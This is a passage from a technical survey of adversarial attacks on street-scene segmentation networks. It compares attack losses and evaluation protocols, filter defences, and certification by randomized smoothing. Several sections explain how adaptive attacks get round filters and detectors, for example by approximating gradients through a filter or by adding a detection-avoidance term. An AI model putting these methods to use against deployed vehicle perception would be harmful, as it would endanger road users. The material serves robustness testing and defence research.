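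They tested SEA on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, and ADE20K, which has 150 classes of objects and surroundings. SEA lowered pixel accuracy by up to 17.2 points more than SegPGD did, and mIoU by up to 10.3 points more. Both of these gaps were on one adversarially trained network at a budget of 12/255. On the same network at 4/255, the two attacks differed by only 0.1 points, so the choice of attack matters most where a network is close to failing. SEA also takes 900 steps, against 300 for SegPGD, so some of its lead must come from the extra computation. Raising the steps per loss from 300 to 500 lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points further.

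The search procedure can matter as much as the loss. Agnihotri and colleagues report that CosPGD clearly outperforms SegPGD, but in tests by Croce and colleagues it reduced pixel accuracy less than SegPGD in every comparison. Croce's group had to write their own versions of both attacks, with a fixed step size and a fixed budget, and their formula for CosPGD differs slightly from the original. A 2026 study ran every attack with SEA's search procedure. On what appears to be the same network, at 12/255, CosPGD reduced pixel accuracy to 34.6%, compared with 56.6% in the earlier tests, and did more damage than SegPGD.

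### TsallisPGD

That study, by Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, starts from a family of losses with an adjustable parameter q:

L_q = (1 − p_y^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For other values, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y^(1−q). When q is below 1, this factor is small for pixels the network already gets very wrong, and lowering q makes it even smaller.

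The parameter also determines which pixels have the most influence. Multiplying the earlier lower bound by the square of the new factor gives an expression proportional to p_y^(2(1−q)) · (1 − p_y)². Matyasko and colleagues use this as a proxy for the squared gradient length. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives (1 − q)/p_y = 1/(1 − p_y), so the peak is at

p* = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

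For q = 0, the loss is 1 − p_y and the peak is at p_y = 1/2, where a pixel with one rival class is about to change label. For q = −1, the loss is (1 − p_y²)/2 and the peak is at p_y = 2/3, where the network still labels pixels correctly.

The table below gives the gradient length for a pixel with one rival class, calculated from these formulas without the constant factor √2. Only comparisons within a column matter, because PGD uses the sign of the summed gradient, not its size.

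| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon | Tsallis, q = 0 | Tsallis, q = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| 0.67 | 0.333 | 0.102 | 0.222 | 0.148 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.137 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

No fixed q was best everywhere. On one hardened Cityscapes network, q = −2 gave the lowest pixel accuracy at the smallest budget and q = 0 the lowest mIoU. TsallisPGD therefore raises q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack, which moves the peak from 3/4 down to 0. Ending on plain cross-entropy (q = 1) is presumably meant to keep flipped pixels from flipping back, like the rising λ in SegPGD. Matyasko and colleagues chose this schedule from six candidates on separate validation images and then left it unchanged.

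They compared six attacks, each with 300 steps and the same search procedure, in 21 settings. The table below shows some of their Cityscapes results for PSPNet, as pixel accuracy / mIoU in per cent. Without an attack, the undefended network scored 95.3 / 68.6 and the adversarially trained one 94.9 / 64.7. Lower scores mean a stronger attack, and a rank of 1 is best.

| Attack | Undefended, 0.25/255 | Trained, 0.25/255 | Trained, 0.5/255 | Trained, 1/255 | Average rank, all 21 settings |
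|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.1 / 12.9 | 72.0 / 34.9 | 42.2 / 20.0 | 16.2 / 6.4 | 5.95 / 5.86 |
| SegPGD | 14.1 / 9.2 | 66.9 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 18.3 | 12.4 / 5.8 | 4.05 / 3.52 |
| CosPGD | 7.9 / 5.8 | 64.7 / 32.1 | 27.1 / 14.0 | 3.0 / 1.5 | 2.81 / 2.57 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 9.0 / 6.5 | 66.0 / 32.4 | 29.2 / 14.3 | 3.8 / 1.8 | 3.71 / 3.86 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 6.5 / 5.0 | 63.7 / 32.8 | 26.2 / 13.9 | 2.7 / 1.6 | 2.43 / 2.76 |
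| TsallisPGD | 7.2 / 5.6 | 62.9 / 32.8 | 27.3 / 14.1 | 4.1 / 2.1 | 1.38 / 1.57 |

TsallisPGD has the best average rank by a wide margin, mostly because of its results on PASCAL VOC and ADE20K. In the street-scene results above, it comes first only once, for pixel accuracy on the trained network at 0.25/255. In the other street-scene results, masked cross-entropy or CosPGD does slightly more damage. For a road network, it is safer to conclude that any of these three attacks is much better than plain cross-entropy.

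Matyasko and colleagues did not compare TsallisPGD with the full SEA ensemble. On the PASCAL VOC network mentioned above, at 12/255, TsallisPGD reduced pixel accuracy to 30.7% and mIoU to 9.7%. Croce and colleagues had reduced them further with SEA, to 28.1% and 5.5%, using three times as many steps, so one good attack still does not replace several.

The budgets in the table are tiny. A change of 1/255, a single brightness level, was enough to bring the trained network's pixel accuracy below 5%. The smaller budgets are fractions of a level, which an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store. They are useful for comparing attacks and networks, but an attacker who tampers with an 8-bit camera stream could not use them.

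### Keeping the worst of ten attacks

In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a newer attack that starts with pixels whose confidence scores mark them as sensitive, then spreads the perturbation's effect to more confident pixels. They report that it is stronger than existing attacks. Even with a better rule for weighting pixels, though, each run yields only one perturbation, and different runs can succeed on different pixels.

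In *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025) attacked Cityscapes images by changing only a square of 100 × 100 pixels at the centre. An attack on all classes at once gave almost the same output as an attack on the road alone, probably because most pixels were road. They then attacked only the cars, which made the network misclassify some of the car pixels. When they removed those pixels from the loss and attacked again, the network misclassified further car pixels, and still more in a third run.

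Some evaluations combine several attack runs by counting a pixel as wrong if any run fooled it. This reveals vulnerable pixels that a single attack would miss. However, the combined label map is not the network's output for any one image, so its score can be lower than any single perturbation could achieve, and it doesn't show how many pixels an attacker could flip at once.

In 2024, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, combined attacks without this drawback. They ran ten attacks on every image at a budget of 8/255 and kept, for each image, the one result that did the most damage. Every score then comes from a real perturbed image. The ten attacks search in different ways:

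- Four came from an earlier version of SEA, which had four losses instead of three.
- Two were new and used Adam, an optimiser common in training, to choose the steps. One raises cross-entropy and the other lowers the cosine similarity between the raw scores and the correct labels.
- Four look for a small perturbation that achieves a set amount of damage, instead of the most damage within a set budget. They are ALMAProx, PDPGD and two versions of an older method called DAG. Halmosi and colleagues scaled down any perturbation that exceeded the budget.

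ALMAProx, for instance, searches for the smallest change to an image that makes 99% of its pixels wrong. It is useful alongside other attacks but is a poor test on its own. Croce and colleagues compared it with their masked loss on 160 images, and the two did about equally well against an undefended network. Against an adversarially trained network, with a budget of 32/255, the masked loss reached the 99% target on every image, while ALMAProx failed on 77% of them.

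Halmosi and colleagues found even larger gaps between attacks. On one adversarially trained Cityscapes network, the least effective of the ten attacks lowered mIoU only from 49.6% to 45.3%. The most effective single attack lowered it to 0.6%, and taking the worst result across the attacks for each image gave 0.02%. Testing with only the least effective attack would have made the defence look nearly perfect. The most effective attack also varied between networks, so a tester cannot pick it in advance.

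The protocol measures what the network can withstand, so it doesn't matter how long the search takes. Ten attacks of several hundred steps per image are far more than anyone could run against a moving car.

### Two ways of averaging IoU

Halmosi and colleagues also showed that the choice of average can hide damage. The pooled score that Cordts and colleagues use is the class-wise mIoU, and the average of separate image scores is the image-wise mIoU. With C classes and N images, and with c and n standing for the class and the image:

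class-wise mIoU = (1/C) Σ_c [ Σ_n TP_cn / Σ_n (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

image-wise mIoU = (1/NC) Σ_n Σ_c [ TP_cn / (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

Suppose a network is scored only on the pedestrian class, using two images with one pedestrian each. In the first image, the pedestrian is nearby and covers 9,900 pixels, and the network finds all of those pixels. In the second, the pedestrian is distant and covers 100 pixels, and the network misses all of them. There are no false positives. Pooling the pixel counts gives a score of 9,900 / 10,000, or 99%, while averaging the scores by image gives (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%. Only the image-wise score makes it obvious that the network missed one of the two pedestrians.

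Attacks can leave image-wise mIoU far below class-wise mIoU. On PASCAL VOC, an adversarially trained network from Croce and colleagues kept a class-wise mIoU of 32.8% under the ten attacks but an image-wise mIoU of only 13.2%. The attacks tended to remove small objects from the segmentation and leave large ones partly intact. The networks that Halmosi and colleagues tested on Cityscapes did not show this gap under attack, so it depends on the network and the images. Testers should still report both figures, because small and distant pedestrians are the ones a driving system most needs to notice early.

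Class-wise and image-wise scores differ even without an attack. The same undefended PSPNet scored 66.3% class-wise and 52.6% image-wise on clean Cityscapes images. The image-wise score also depends on the rule used for classes missing from an image. Such a rule is needed because the formula gives 0/0 for buses, for example, when the image contains none and the network predicts none.

Keeping the worst result for each image works for pixel accuracy and image-wise mIoU, but it may not minimise class-wise mIoU, because replacing one image's result changes the totals for whole classes. SEA therefore starts from the single attack with the lowest mIoU, goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. After 5 to 10 rounds, further switching usually doesn't lower it any more.

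### Attacks that take the defence into account

All the attacks above rely on the gradient to find changes to the image that damage the segmentation. Some defences make the gradient unreliable for this without making the network any harder to fool, an effect known as gradient masking. The colour reduction in feature squeezing is one example, if it filters the image before the network receives it. It rounds brightness values, so the gradient through the filter is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it to choose a perturbation. Some small changes still survive the rounding, so there may be many damaging perturbations that the attack can no longer find.

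*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that this flaw was common in published defences of image classifiers, and that attackers could get around it. An attacker who knows about the rounding can apply it when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate but usually good enough to follow. If the defence alters the image at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. If the defence runs many steps in sequence and the gradient fades, the attacker can replace the sequence with a simpler function that behaves similarly. An attack designed to defeat a particular defence in this way is called an adaptive attack.

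Segmentation defences have often not been tested with such attacks. Croce and colleagues point to two that remove noise from the image before segmentation, one with a trained network and one with a classical filter. Their inventors tested them only against attacks of limited strength, and similar defences for classifiers had failed against stronger attacks.

Several checks can expose gradient masking. If the budget is large enough, any white-box attack should bring accuracy close to zero, because the attacker can then replace the scene. Croce and colleagues used this check to confirm that their gradients were sound. An iterated attack that runs long enough should also do more damage than a single step. Finally, a white-box attack should do more damage than perturbations computed on another network; if it does less, its gradients are suspect. On ADE20K at 8/255, perturbations computed on one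 adversarially trained network left another with 63.1% pixel accuracy, while SEA with full access left it with 33.3%.

SEA does not guard against gradient masking, as Croce and colleagues acknowledge, so it can overestimate any defence that works by hiding gradients. AutoAttack, the standard test suite for classifiers, includes a black-box attack that needs no gradients. SEA does not, because nobody had yet built an efficient one for segmentation. Such overestimates are rarely a problem with adversarial training, but they are a serious one with filters.

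A fair test of a filter or other preprocessor includes it in the attack, so that every step accounts for its effect. Many experiments instead compute the perturbation on the undefended network and then filter the perturbed image. This simulates an attacker who does not know about the filter. Such attackers exist, and the result is worth reporting, but it does not show how well the filter works against an attacker who knows about it.

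A detector requires a different objective, because the attacker now has to fool the network and avoid an alarm with the same image. One way is to maximise

J(x′, y) − c · D(x′)

where J is the segmentation loss, D is the detector's suspicion score for the altered image x′, and c sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The tester should try several values of c, count an attack as successful only if the labels are wrong and no alarm sounds, and state how often the detector flags clean images. Without that last number, a detector that rejects every image would get a perfect score. Halmosi and colleagues do not regard detection as a hard defence, since an attacker can construct inputs that mislead several models or tasks simultaneously. They add that the inventors of such detectors say so too. How difficult this is for a particular detector remains a question for experiment.

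### Upper and lower bounds

Even a good adaptive attack can show that a defence fails but not that it is robust. A network's true robust accuracy on a set of images is its accuracy under the worst perturbations that the budget allows. An attack may miss those perturbations, so the accuracy measured after it is an upper bound on the true value. A better attack can only lower that bound.

A certificate gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack, because its guarantee covers every perturbation within the budget, either with certainty or with a stated probability. Certificates for segmentation usually cover individual pixels. If a certificate covers 35% of the pixels and their labels are correct, no allowed perturbation can push accuracy below 35%. If the best attack leaves accuracy at 60%, the true worst-case accuracy is between 35% and 60%. A wide gap may mean that the attack is weak, that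 the certification method is too cautious, or both.

A certificate guarantees that a pixel's label will not change, but the label may still be wrong, so only pixels that are both certified and correctly labelled count towards the lower bound. The guarantee also holds only for the stated budget and type of perturbation, so a certificate for changes of up to 2/255 in every colour value does not cover an attack with a printed poster.

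### Reading a reported result

The following questions help to judge a reported robustness score:

1. **What was the budget?** A score at 1/255 and one at 8/255 are not comparable. The score without an attack should stand next to both.
2. **Did the attacker know about the defence?** If the defence filters images, look for an attack that includes the filter. If it raises alarms, look for one that tries to avoid them.
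3. **Which loss did the attack use, and for how many steps?** Ten steps of plain cross-entropy are a weak test. Look for a curve that has levelled off as the number of steps increases.
4. **How many different attacks were there?** The score should combine the worst result for each image, and not average over the attacks.
5. **Does the defence fail when it should?** If accuracy stays high at a very large budget, or if borrowed perturbations beat white-box ones, suspect gradient masking.
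6. **Which score is it?** Pixel accuracy, class-wise mIoU and image-wise mIoU can give very different impressions. For driving, look for the scores of pedestrians and other small classes.
7. **Did clean and attacked images go through the same steps?** Halmosi and colleagues found that some earlier studies averaged the predictions for an image and its mirror image, but only for clean images. This raises the clean score alone. Resizing and cropping can also change the results.
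8. **Which images did the authors use?** Several of the strongest attacks have results mainly on everyday photographs, and their ranking can change on street scenes.
9. **Is the number an attack result or a certificate?** An attack result may fall when someone finds a better attack. A certificate does not, but it applies only to the perturbations it covers.

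## Altering the image before it reaches the network

A filter between the camera and the network is the least intrusive defence, because it leaves the deployed network unchanged. It alters every frame by the same fixed rule, attacked or not, and the network segments the result. *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense* (Kapoor, Bär and colleagues, 2020) describes the ideal filter g with two equations: g(x) = x for a clean image x, and g(x′) = x for its attacked version x′. A filter with both properties could run all the time, without a detector to switch it on. No real filter has both, because a street scene contains genuine detail as faint as a perturbation, such as the texture of asphalt or the outline of a distant cyclist, and whatever removes the perturbation also removes some of that detail. A filter's value therefore depends on how much segmentation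 quality it restores on attacked images and how much it loses on clean ones.

### Averaging pixels that look alike

Non-local means is a denoising method from photo restoration, and Bär and colleagues tried it on ICNet. It replaces each pixel's value with a weighted average of other pixels' values. An ordinary blur gives the most weight to the nearest pixels, whereas non-local means gives it to the pixels whose surroundings look most similar:

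xᵢ(new) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

wᵢⱼ = (1/αᵢ) · exp(−‖Pᵢ − Pⱼ‖² / h²)

Here Pᵢ and Pⱼ are small patches centred on pixels i and j. The term ‖Pᵢ − Pⱼ‖² adds up the squared differences between the patches, and differences near the centre count most. The filter strength h determines how different two patches can be before the weight becomes negligible, and αᵢ scales the weights so that they add up to 1.

For example, an attack might raise a road pixel next to a dark car from 120 to 128. Two other road pixels have values of 120 and 121, and their patches each differ from the attacked pixel's patch by 0.5h². A pixel on the car has a value of 30, and its patch differs by 6h². Before scaling, the weights are 1 for the attacked pixel, 0.61 for each of the other road pixels and 0.002 for the car pixel. The attacked pixel's new value is 124, so about half of the perturbation is gone and the edge of the car is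 still sharp. A plain average of the four values would be 100.

The averaging is meant to break up the exact local arrangement of many small changes that an adversarial perturbation depends on. Comparing every pixel of a 2048 × 1024 image with every other would take 4.4 trillion patch comparisons, so Bär's group searched only a 9 × 9 square around each pixel, using patches of 7 × 7 pixels. This still takes 170 million comparisons per image. They set the filter strength h to 2.15 times an estimate of the image's noise, so noisier images got stronger filtering.

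### Rebuilding the image from clean patches

Image quilting replaces every pixel in a camera frame with pixels from clean images. Before the vehicle drives, the defender cuts many small patches from clean street images and stores them. During driving, the filter divides each frame into patches of the same size and replaces each one with the most similar stored patch, whether or not an attacker has altered it. An attacker can still influence which patches the filter picks, but cannot insert pixel values of their own.

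For ICNet, Bär and colleagues collected one million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from the Cityscapes training images. A larger collection contains closer matches but takes longer to search. Smaller patches also match more closely, up to a point. A full-size frame has about 84,000 patches even if they do not overlap, and checking each against the whole collection would take about 84 billion comparisons. A search index would reduce this number, but quilting every frame from a camera that delivers 20 per second would still be demanding.

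### Both filters on ICNet

Bär and colleagues tested the two filters, separately and together, against the attack that erases pedestrians or cars and against Fast Feature Fool, the universal perturbation that can be computed without street images. The table gives mIoU in per cent over the Cityscapes validation set. ICNet scored 67.3% without an attack or a filter.

| Attack (ε = 10) | No filter | Non-local means | Quilting | Both filters |
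|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing one class | 57.6 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| Universal perturbation | 4.6 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 46.0 |

Quilting did slightly better than non-local means against the erasing attack, and non-local means did clearly better against the universal perturbation. Together they recovered 59% of the lost mIoU against the erasing attack and 66% against the universal perturbation. Against the universal perturbation, non-local means alone gained 21.1 points and quilting alone gained 14.2, while the two together gained 41.4, more than the sum of their separate gains. This means they do not simply remove the same part of the perturbation. Nobody had tuned the settings, and better ones might recover more.

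Even with both filters, the universal perturbation left the network 21 points below its clean score. The result for the erasing attack is hard to interpret because mIoU averages over 19 classes. A rise from 57.6% to 63.3% could mean that the network labels most pedestrians correctly again, or that the filters mainly repaired stray errors in other classes. In the example images, the erased objects reappeared more fully with both filters than with either alone, but only a separate score for pedestrians would show how well they were recovered across the whole set.

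Bär's group did not report how the filters affect clean images, which are nearly all that a vehicle would be filtering. They also computed the perturbations on ICNet without the filters, so the experiment does not show how well the filters work against an attacker who knows about them.

### Discarding fine detail

Filters that need less computation rely on the idea that perturbations consist largely of fine detail. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies, which change slowly across the picture, to high frequencies, which change from pixel to pixel. A low-pass filter computes the strength of every pattern, deletes those above a cut-off frequency and rebuilds the image from the rest. This blurs the image, because sharp edges also depend on high frequencies.

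JPEG compression does something similar in blocks of 8 × 8 values. It describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns, divides each pattern's strength by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are larger for fine patterns. If the step is 20, a pattern with strength 7 disappears, because 7/20 rounds to zero. A pattern with strength 13 becomes stronger, because 13/20 rounds to one, which is decoded as a strength of 20. Compression therefore removes many faint patterns but strengthens some others.

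In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigations on Scene Segmentation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhu, Adepu and colleagues (2023) tested both filters on Cityscapes, along with three others that reduce the number of colour levels, smooth the image or keep only its main components. They attacked the Dual-GCN network with ten-step attacks of increasing strength, then filtered the perturbed images. Without filtering, the attacks could lower the network's mIoU from about 76% to about 12%.

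The low-pass filter, which kept the lowest 20% of frequencies, helped at every attack strength. JPEG at a quality setting of 75 did little against weak attacks but was the best of the five against strong ones. Both discard high frequencies, so Zhu and colleagues inferred that the perturbations contain a lot of high-frequency content.

All five filters lowered the score on clean images, though, and low-pass filtering was among the worst. This loss mattered more when the attacker had no access to the network, because the same perturbations did much less damage to ICNet, which was not used to compute them. None of the filters helped against the weaker perturbations, where filtering could lower mIoU as much as the attack did. JPEG helped only at strengths of 30 to 35 and above, on a scale that ended at 40.

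Such filters had seemed more effective in earlier work on classifiers. Zhu's group suggest that this is because, in a photograph of one object, the object is still recognisable after blurring. A segmentation network has to place the boundary of every object, and blurring moves or removes boundaries.

In Kapoor and colleagues' tests on ICNet and the older FCN, by contrast, JPEG and three other simple filters raised mIoU very little. Most of the simple filters also moved the image further from the clean original, measured by average squared difference, than the attack had. Different settings may explain why the two studies disagree. Kapoor's group used a JPEG quality of 90, which discards less than 75 does, and most of their attacks were fairly weak (ε = 5 or 10).

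### Suppressing the frequencies that attacks use

A low-pass filter suppresses all high frequencies, whereas the Wiener filter, a standard tool in signal processing, weakens each frequency according to how much noise it usually carries. Using it as a defence requires knowing which frequencies adversarial perturbations occupy. Kapoor and colleagues found that these frequencies are surprisingly regular.

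Averaged over all 2,975 Cityscapes training images, the frequency spectra of perturbations made for ICNet showed a regular grid of peaks that was absent from the spectra of clean images. The grid hardly changed with the image, the perturbation budget, the number of attack steps or even the type of attack. The spectra of perturbations made for FCN showed a box shape instead.

The grid pattern therefore had to come from the network. ICNet resizes its data at six points, and the gradient that shapes the perturbation passes back through all of them. When Kapoor's group replaced the resizing method with more sophisticated ones, the grid became fainter. Images from generative networks show similar traces for a similar reason.

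The filter multiplies the strength of each frequency k by a factor G between 0 and 1:

G(k) = |X(k)|² / (|X(k)|² + |R(k)|²)

|X(k)|² is the power of the clean image at that frequency and |R(k)|² is the power of the perturbation. If the image is nine times as powerful as the perturbation, G is 0.9 and the frequency passes almost unchanged. If the perturbation is nine times as powerful, G is 0.1. Among all filters of this multiplying kind, this choice gives the smallest average squared error, provided that image and perturbation are uncorrelated.

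A vehicle never has the clean image and the perturbation separately, so the defender computes G in advance for many training images and averages the results into a single fixed filter, either for one type of attack or for several. Applying the filter takes a Fourier transform, one multiplication per frequency and an inverse transform, which is far less computation than non-local means or quilting requires.

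A Wiener filter built from six attacks raised mIoU, averaged over the attacks, by about 6 points on ICNet and about 3 on FCN. It lowered mIoU on clean images by only 0.5 points. A filter built from just one of the attacks gained more, about 8 points on ICNet and 3.4 on FCN, even though it was tested on five attacks that were not used to build it. Non-local means gained 5.8 points on ICNet but only 0.6 on FCN. The Wiener filter followed by non-local means was the best combination in every experiment.

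The filter also worked against perturbations limited in total size rather than in the change to each colour value. These results support the claim that different attacks on one network leave similar traces. The traces are specific to that network, however, so a carmaker that replaces ICNet with another design has to compute new perturbations and a new filter. This defence therefore depends more on the network than other image filters do.

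### When the attacker knows about the filter

Croce and colleagues criticised the Wiener filter, a classical filter, because it had been tested only against limited attacks. Their objection is largely right, though Kapoor and colleagues did run one adaptive test. They repeated an attack with a budget of 10 and 20 steps, using the approximation of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, which lets the attacker account for a filter. The Wiener filter left ICNet with a higher mIoU than any other single filter, and adding non-local means raised it further.

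That shows which filter worked best against this attack, but not that any of them is robust. Twenty steps of one attack are a weak test. When Gu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet, it lost much of its remaining mIoU only in later steps.

The filters also differ in how easily an attacker can include them in the gradient calculation. Quilting selects patches and JPEG rounds to whole numbers, and because these steps are abrupt, the attacker needs an approximate gradient. The Wiener filter multiplies by fixed numbers, so its exact gradient is easy to compute. An attacker who knows G can concentrate the perturbation on frequencies where G is close to 1. Street images are strong at these frequencies, so the defender cannot suppress them without damaging the picture. Measuring how much harm such a perturbation can do within the budget would require a longer attack.

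Bär and colleagues acknowledged that attackers had bypassed similar defences. They argued that today's networks are to some extent unsuitable for safety-critical driving if their only protection is filters without certification, and they urged carmakers to work on certification.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing is one way of altering the image that does come with a certificate. It adds noise instead of removing it, runs the network on many noisy copies and takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made it practical for large classifiers in 2019, and *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extended it to segmentation. The network's structure stays the same, but it needs training on noisy images to handle the copies.

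The noise is Gaussian: each colour value changes by a random amount, usually small, with a standard deviation of σ. Suppose that a pixel gets the label "road" in a share p of all possible noisy copies. If an attacker now adds a perturbation, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts slightly. Most of the shifted cloud still overlaps with the old one, so the share of "road" votes cannot change abruptly. For a perturbation of length d, it is at least

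Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

The length d is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. With p = 75% and σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.1 can reduce the share to 61% at most, and "road" still wins. The share can only reach 50% when d equals

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

which is 0.17 in this example. No perturbation shorter than R can change the winner, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. The radius grows with the noise and with the clarity of the vote, but more noise usually makes the vote less clear.

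This reasoning uses only the network's votes, not its inner workings, so it applies to networks of any size. Other kinds of noise give guarantees against other changes to the image, such as rotations.

### Certifying two million pixels at once

Randomised smoothing fails when transferred directly from classification to segmentation. Treating the whole label map as a single answer leaves no majority, because hardly any two noisy copies of the image produce the same map. Another option is to certify each pixel separately and use the smallest radius for the whole image, but a single unstable pixel can then make that radius too small to be useful.

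Fischer and colleagues avoid this by allowing the system to abstain. Their method, SegCertify, works as follows:

1. Run the network on 10 noisy copies and note the most frequent label at each pixel.
2. Run it on 100 fresh copies and count how often each pixel gets that label again.
3. Test for each pixel whether the label's true share exceeds a threshold τ, for example 75%.
4. Keep the labels that pass and abstain at all other pixels.

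The second step needs new copies because a label may have won the small vote partly by chance, and reusing the copies from that vote would count the same chance result twice. Every pixel that passes has the same radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

The third step needs a correction because each test may wrongly pass an unstable pixel, and an image has about two million pixels. If the chance of error were 0.1% per pixel, an image in which every pixel was unstable could have 2,000 false certificates. Fischer's group want the chance of even one false certificate in the whole image to be at most 0.1%. The simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.1% by the number of pixels, so each test's chance of error must be at most about 5 in 10 billion.

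This makes the test much stricter than a simple 75% threshold. If a label's true share were exactly 75%, it would win 98 or more of a pixel's 100 votes about 2 times in 10 billion, and 97 or more about 2 times in a billion. A label therefore needs at least 98 votes to pass.

SegCertify uses the Holm correction, which can pass slightly more pixels than the Bonferroni correction, with the same limit on the overall risk of error. It tests the pixel with the strongest vote first and loosens the threshold after each pass, because fewer tests remain. Once about 77% of the pixels have passed with 98 votes or more, 97 votes are enough for the rest.

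A higher threshold gives a larger radius but needs more copies. At τ = 95%, even 100 unanimous votes are not enough to show that a label's true share exceeds the threshold, because a label with a true share of 95% would receive all 100 votes about once in 170 attempts. Fischer and colleagues used 500 copies for this threshold.

### The certificates on Cityscapes

The results below are for HRNet, a more accurate network than ICNet, on 100 Cityscapes images. "Size" is the scale at which the network processes the image. The time is per image on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

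| System | Size | σ | Radius | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Abstentions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Full | – | – | 97% | 81% | – | 0.5 |
| Trained on noise, no vote | Full | – | – | 91% | 57% | – | 0.5 |
| SegCertify, τ = 75% | Full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 |
| SegCertify, τ = 75% | Full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% | 92 |
| SegCertify, τ = 75% | Half | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 54% | 6% | 76 |
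| SegCertify, τ = 75% | Half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 54% | 10% | 76 |
| SegCertify, τ = 95% | Quarter | 0.25 | 0.41 | 83% | 42% | 11% | 229 |
| SegCertify, τ = 95% | Quarter | 0.50 | 0.82 | 77% | 38% | 20% | 230 |

At the smallest radius, the system certified correct labels for 88% of the pixels, while the ordinary network labelled 97% correctly without any guarantee. mIoU fell much further, from 81% to 59%, and nearly all of that drop came from training on noise rather than from the vote. The abstentions lowered the score only slightly, because they fell mostly on pixels that the network would have got wrong or that are not scored.

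Shrinking the image helps when there is a lot of noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes some of it before the image reaches the network. At σ = 0.5, accuracy almost collapsed with the full-size image but was still 86% with the half-size one.

The radii are very small for images of this size. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, as is usual, changing every value in a full-size image by one brightness level is a perturbation of length 9.8. That is 12 times the largest radius in the table and 58 times the smallest. The smallest radius, 0.17, covers a change of one level in about 600 pixels, or of 0.017 levels in every pixel. Even a limit of 0.25/255 on the change to each value, the smallest at which Croce and colleagues compared attacks, allows perturbations three times as long as the largest certified radius.

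The smoothed system may well withstand larger perturbations than the certificate covers, since a certificate is only a lower bound. But 88% certified accuracy does not mean that 88% of the labels are safe from the attacks on ICNet, which could change every pixel by up to 8 to 10 levels.

Time is the other obstacle. Each image needs 110 runs of the network, and the statistical tests take another 30 seconds. Fischer and colleagues had not optimised their program and expected to make it faster. Better hardware would also help, but a camera at 20 frames per second would still require 2,200 network runs per second. Skipping the certificate would not save much time, because the vote also produces the labels. Using fewer copies would speed up the vote but lead to more abstentions or less certainty.

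### Coarser labels in place of abstentions

When the system abstains at a pixel, the driving software receives no label for it. Often the vote is split between similar classes. If the network labels a pixel "car" in 56 copies, "truck" in 43 and "wall" in one, SegCertify abstains, even though 99 of the 100 labels are vehicles.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, use this agreement. They arrange the 19 Cityscapes classes in a hierarchy, in which a bus is a vehicle and a vehicle is a dynamic obstacle. The system uses a first set of noisy copies to measure how far apart the two leading classes are at each pixel. The closer they are, the coarser the label it tries to certify. It then counts the votes from fresh copies at that level. In the example, "vehicle" gets 99 votes and passes.

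A coarser label contains less information, and a system that labelled everything "obstacle" would be easy to certify and of little use. Anani's group therefore replace certified accuracy with a score that discounts coarse labels. A correct certified label that covers g of the 19 classes counts as

(log 19 − log g) / log 19

so a single class counts as 1 and a group of four as 0.53.

On 100 Cityscapes images, the hierarchy reduced abstentions from 7.3% to 5.2% of pixels, while the discounted score rose only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.90. Abstentions fell by more on ACDC, a set of street scenes in adverse conditions such as fog and darkness, from 21.8% to 16.4%. Anani and colleagues argue that a label showing whether an area is drivable is more useful to a vehicle than no label.

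On Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained at 19.3% of the pixels along object boundaries but at 5.1% elsewhere. The hierarchy lowered these figures to 13.7% and 3.7%. A distant pedestrian is only a few pixels wide and consists mostly of boundary, so a method can abstain on many of the pedestrian's pixels even when its average abstention rate is low.

### Later variants and their cost

*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) combines smoothing with diffusion models, which are generative networks trained to remove noise. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the voting and abstention rule to maps of which pixels influenced a network's decision.

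*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) uses the fact that a pixel's label depends mostly on its surroundings. When certifying one part of the image, the method can add less noise there and more noise far away. For Cityscapes, it divided the image into a 4 × 6 grid and used up to 153,600 noisy samples per output pixel.

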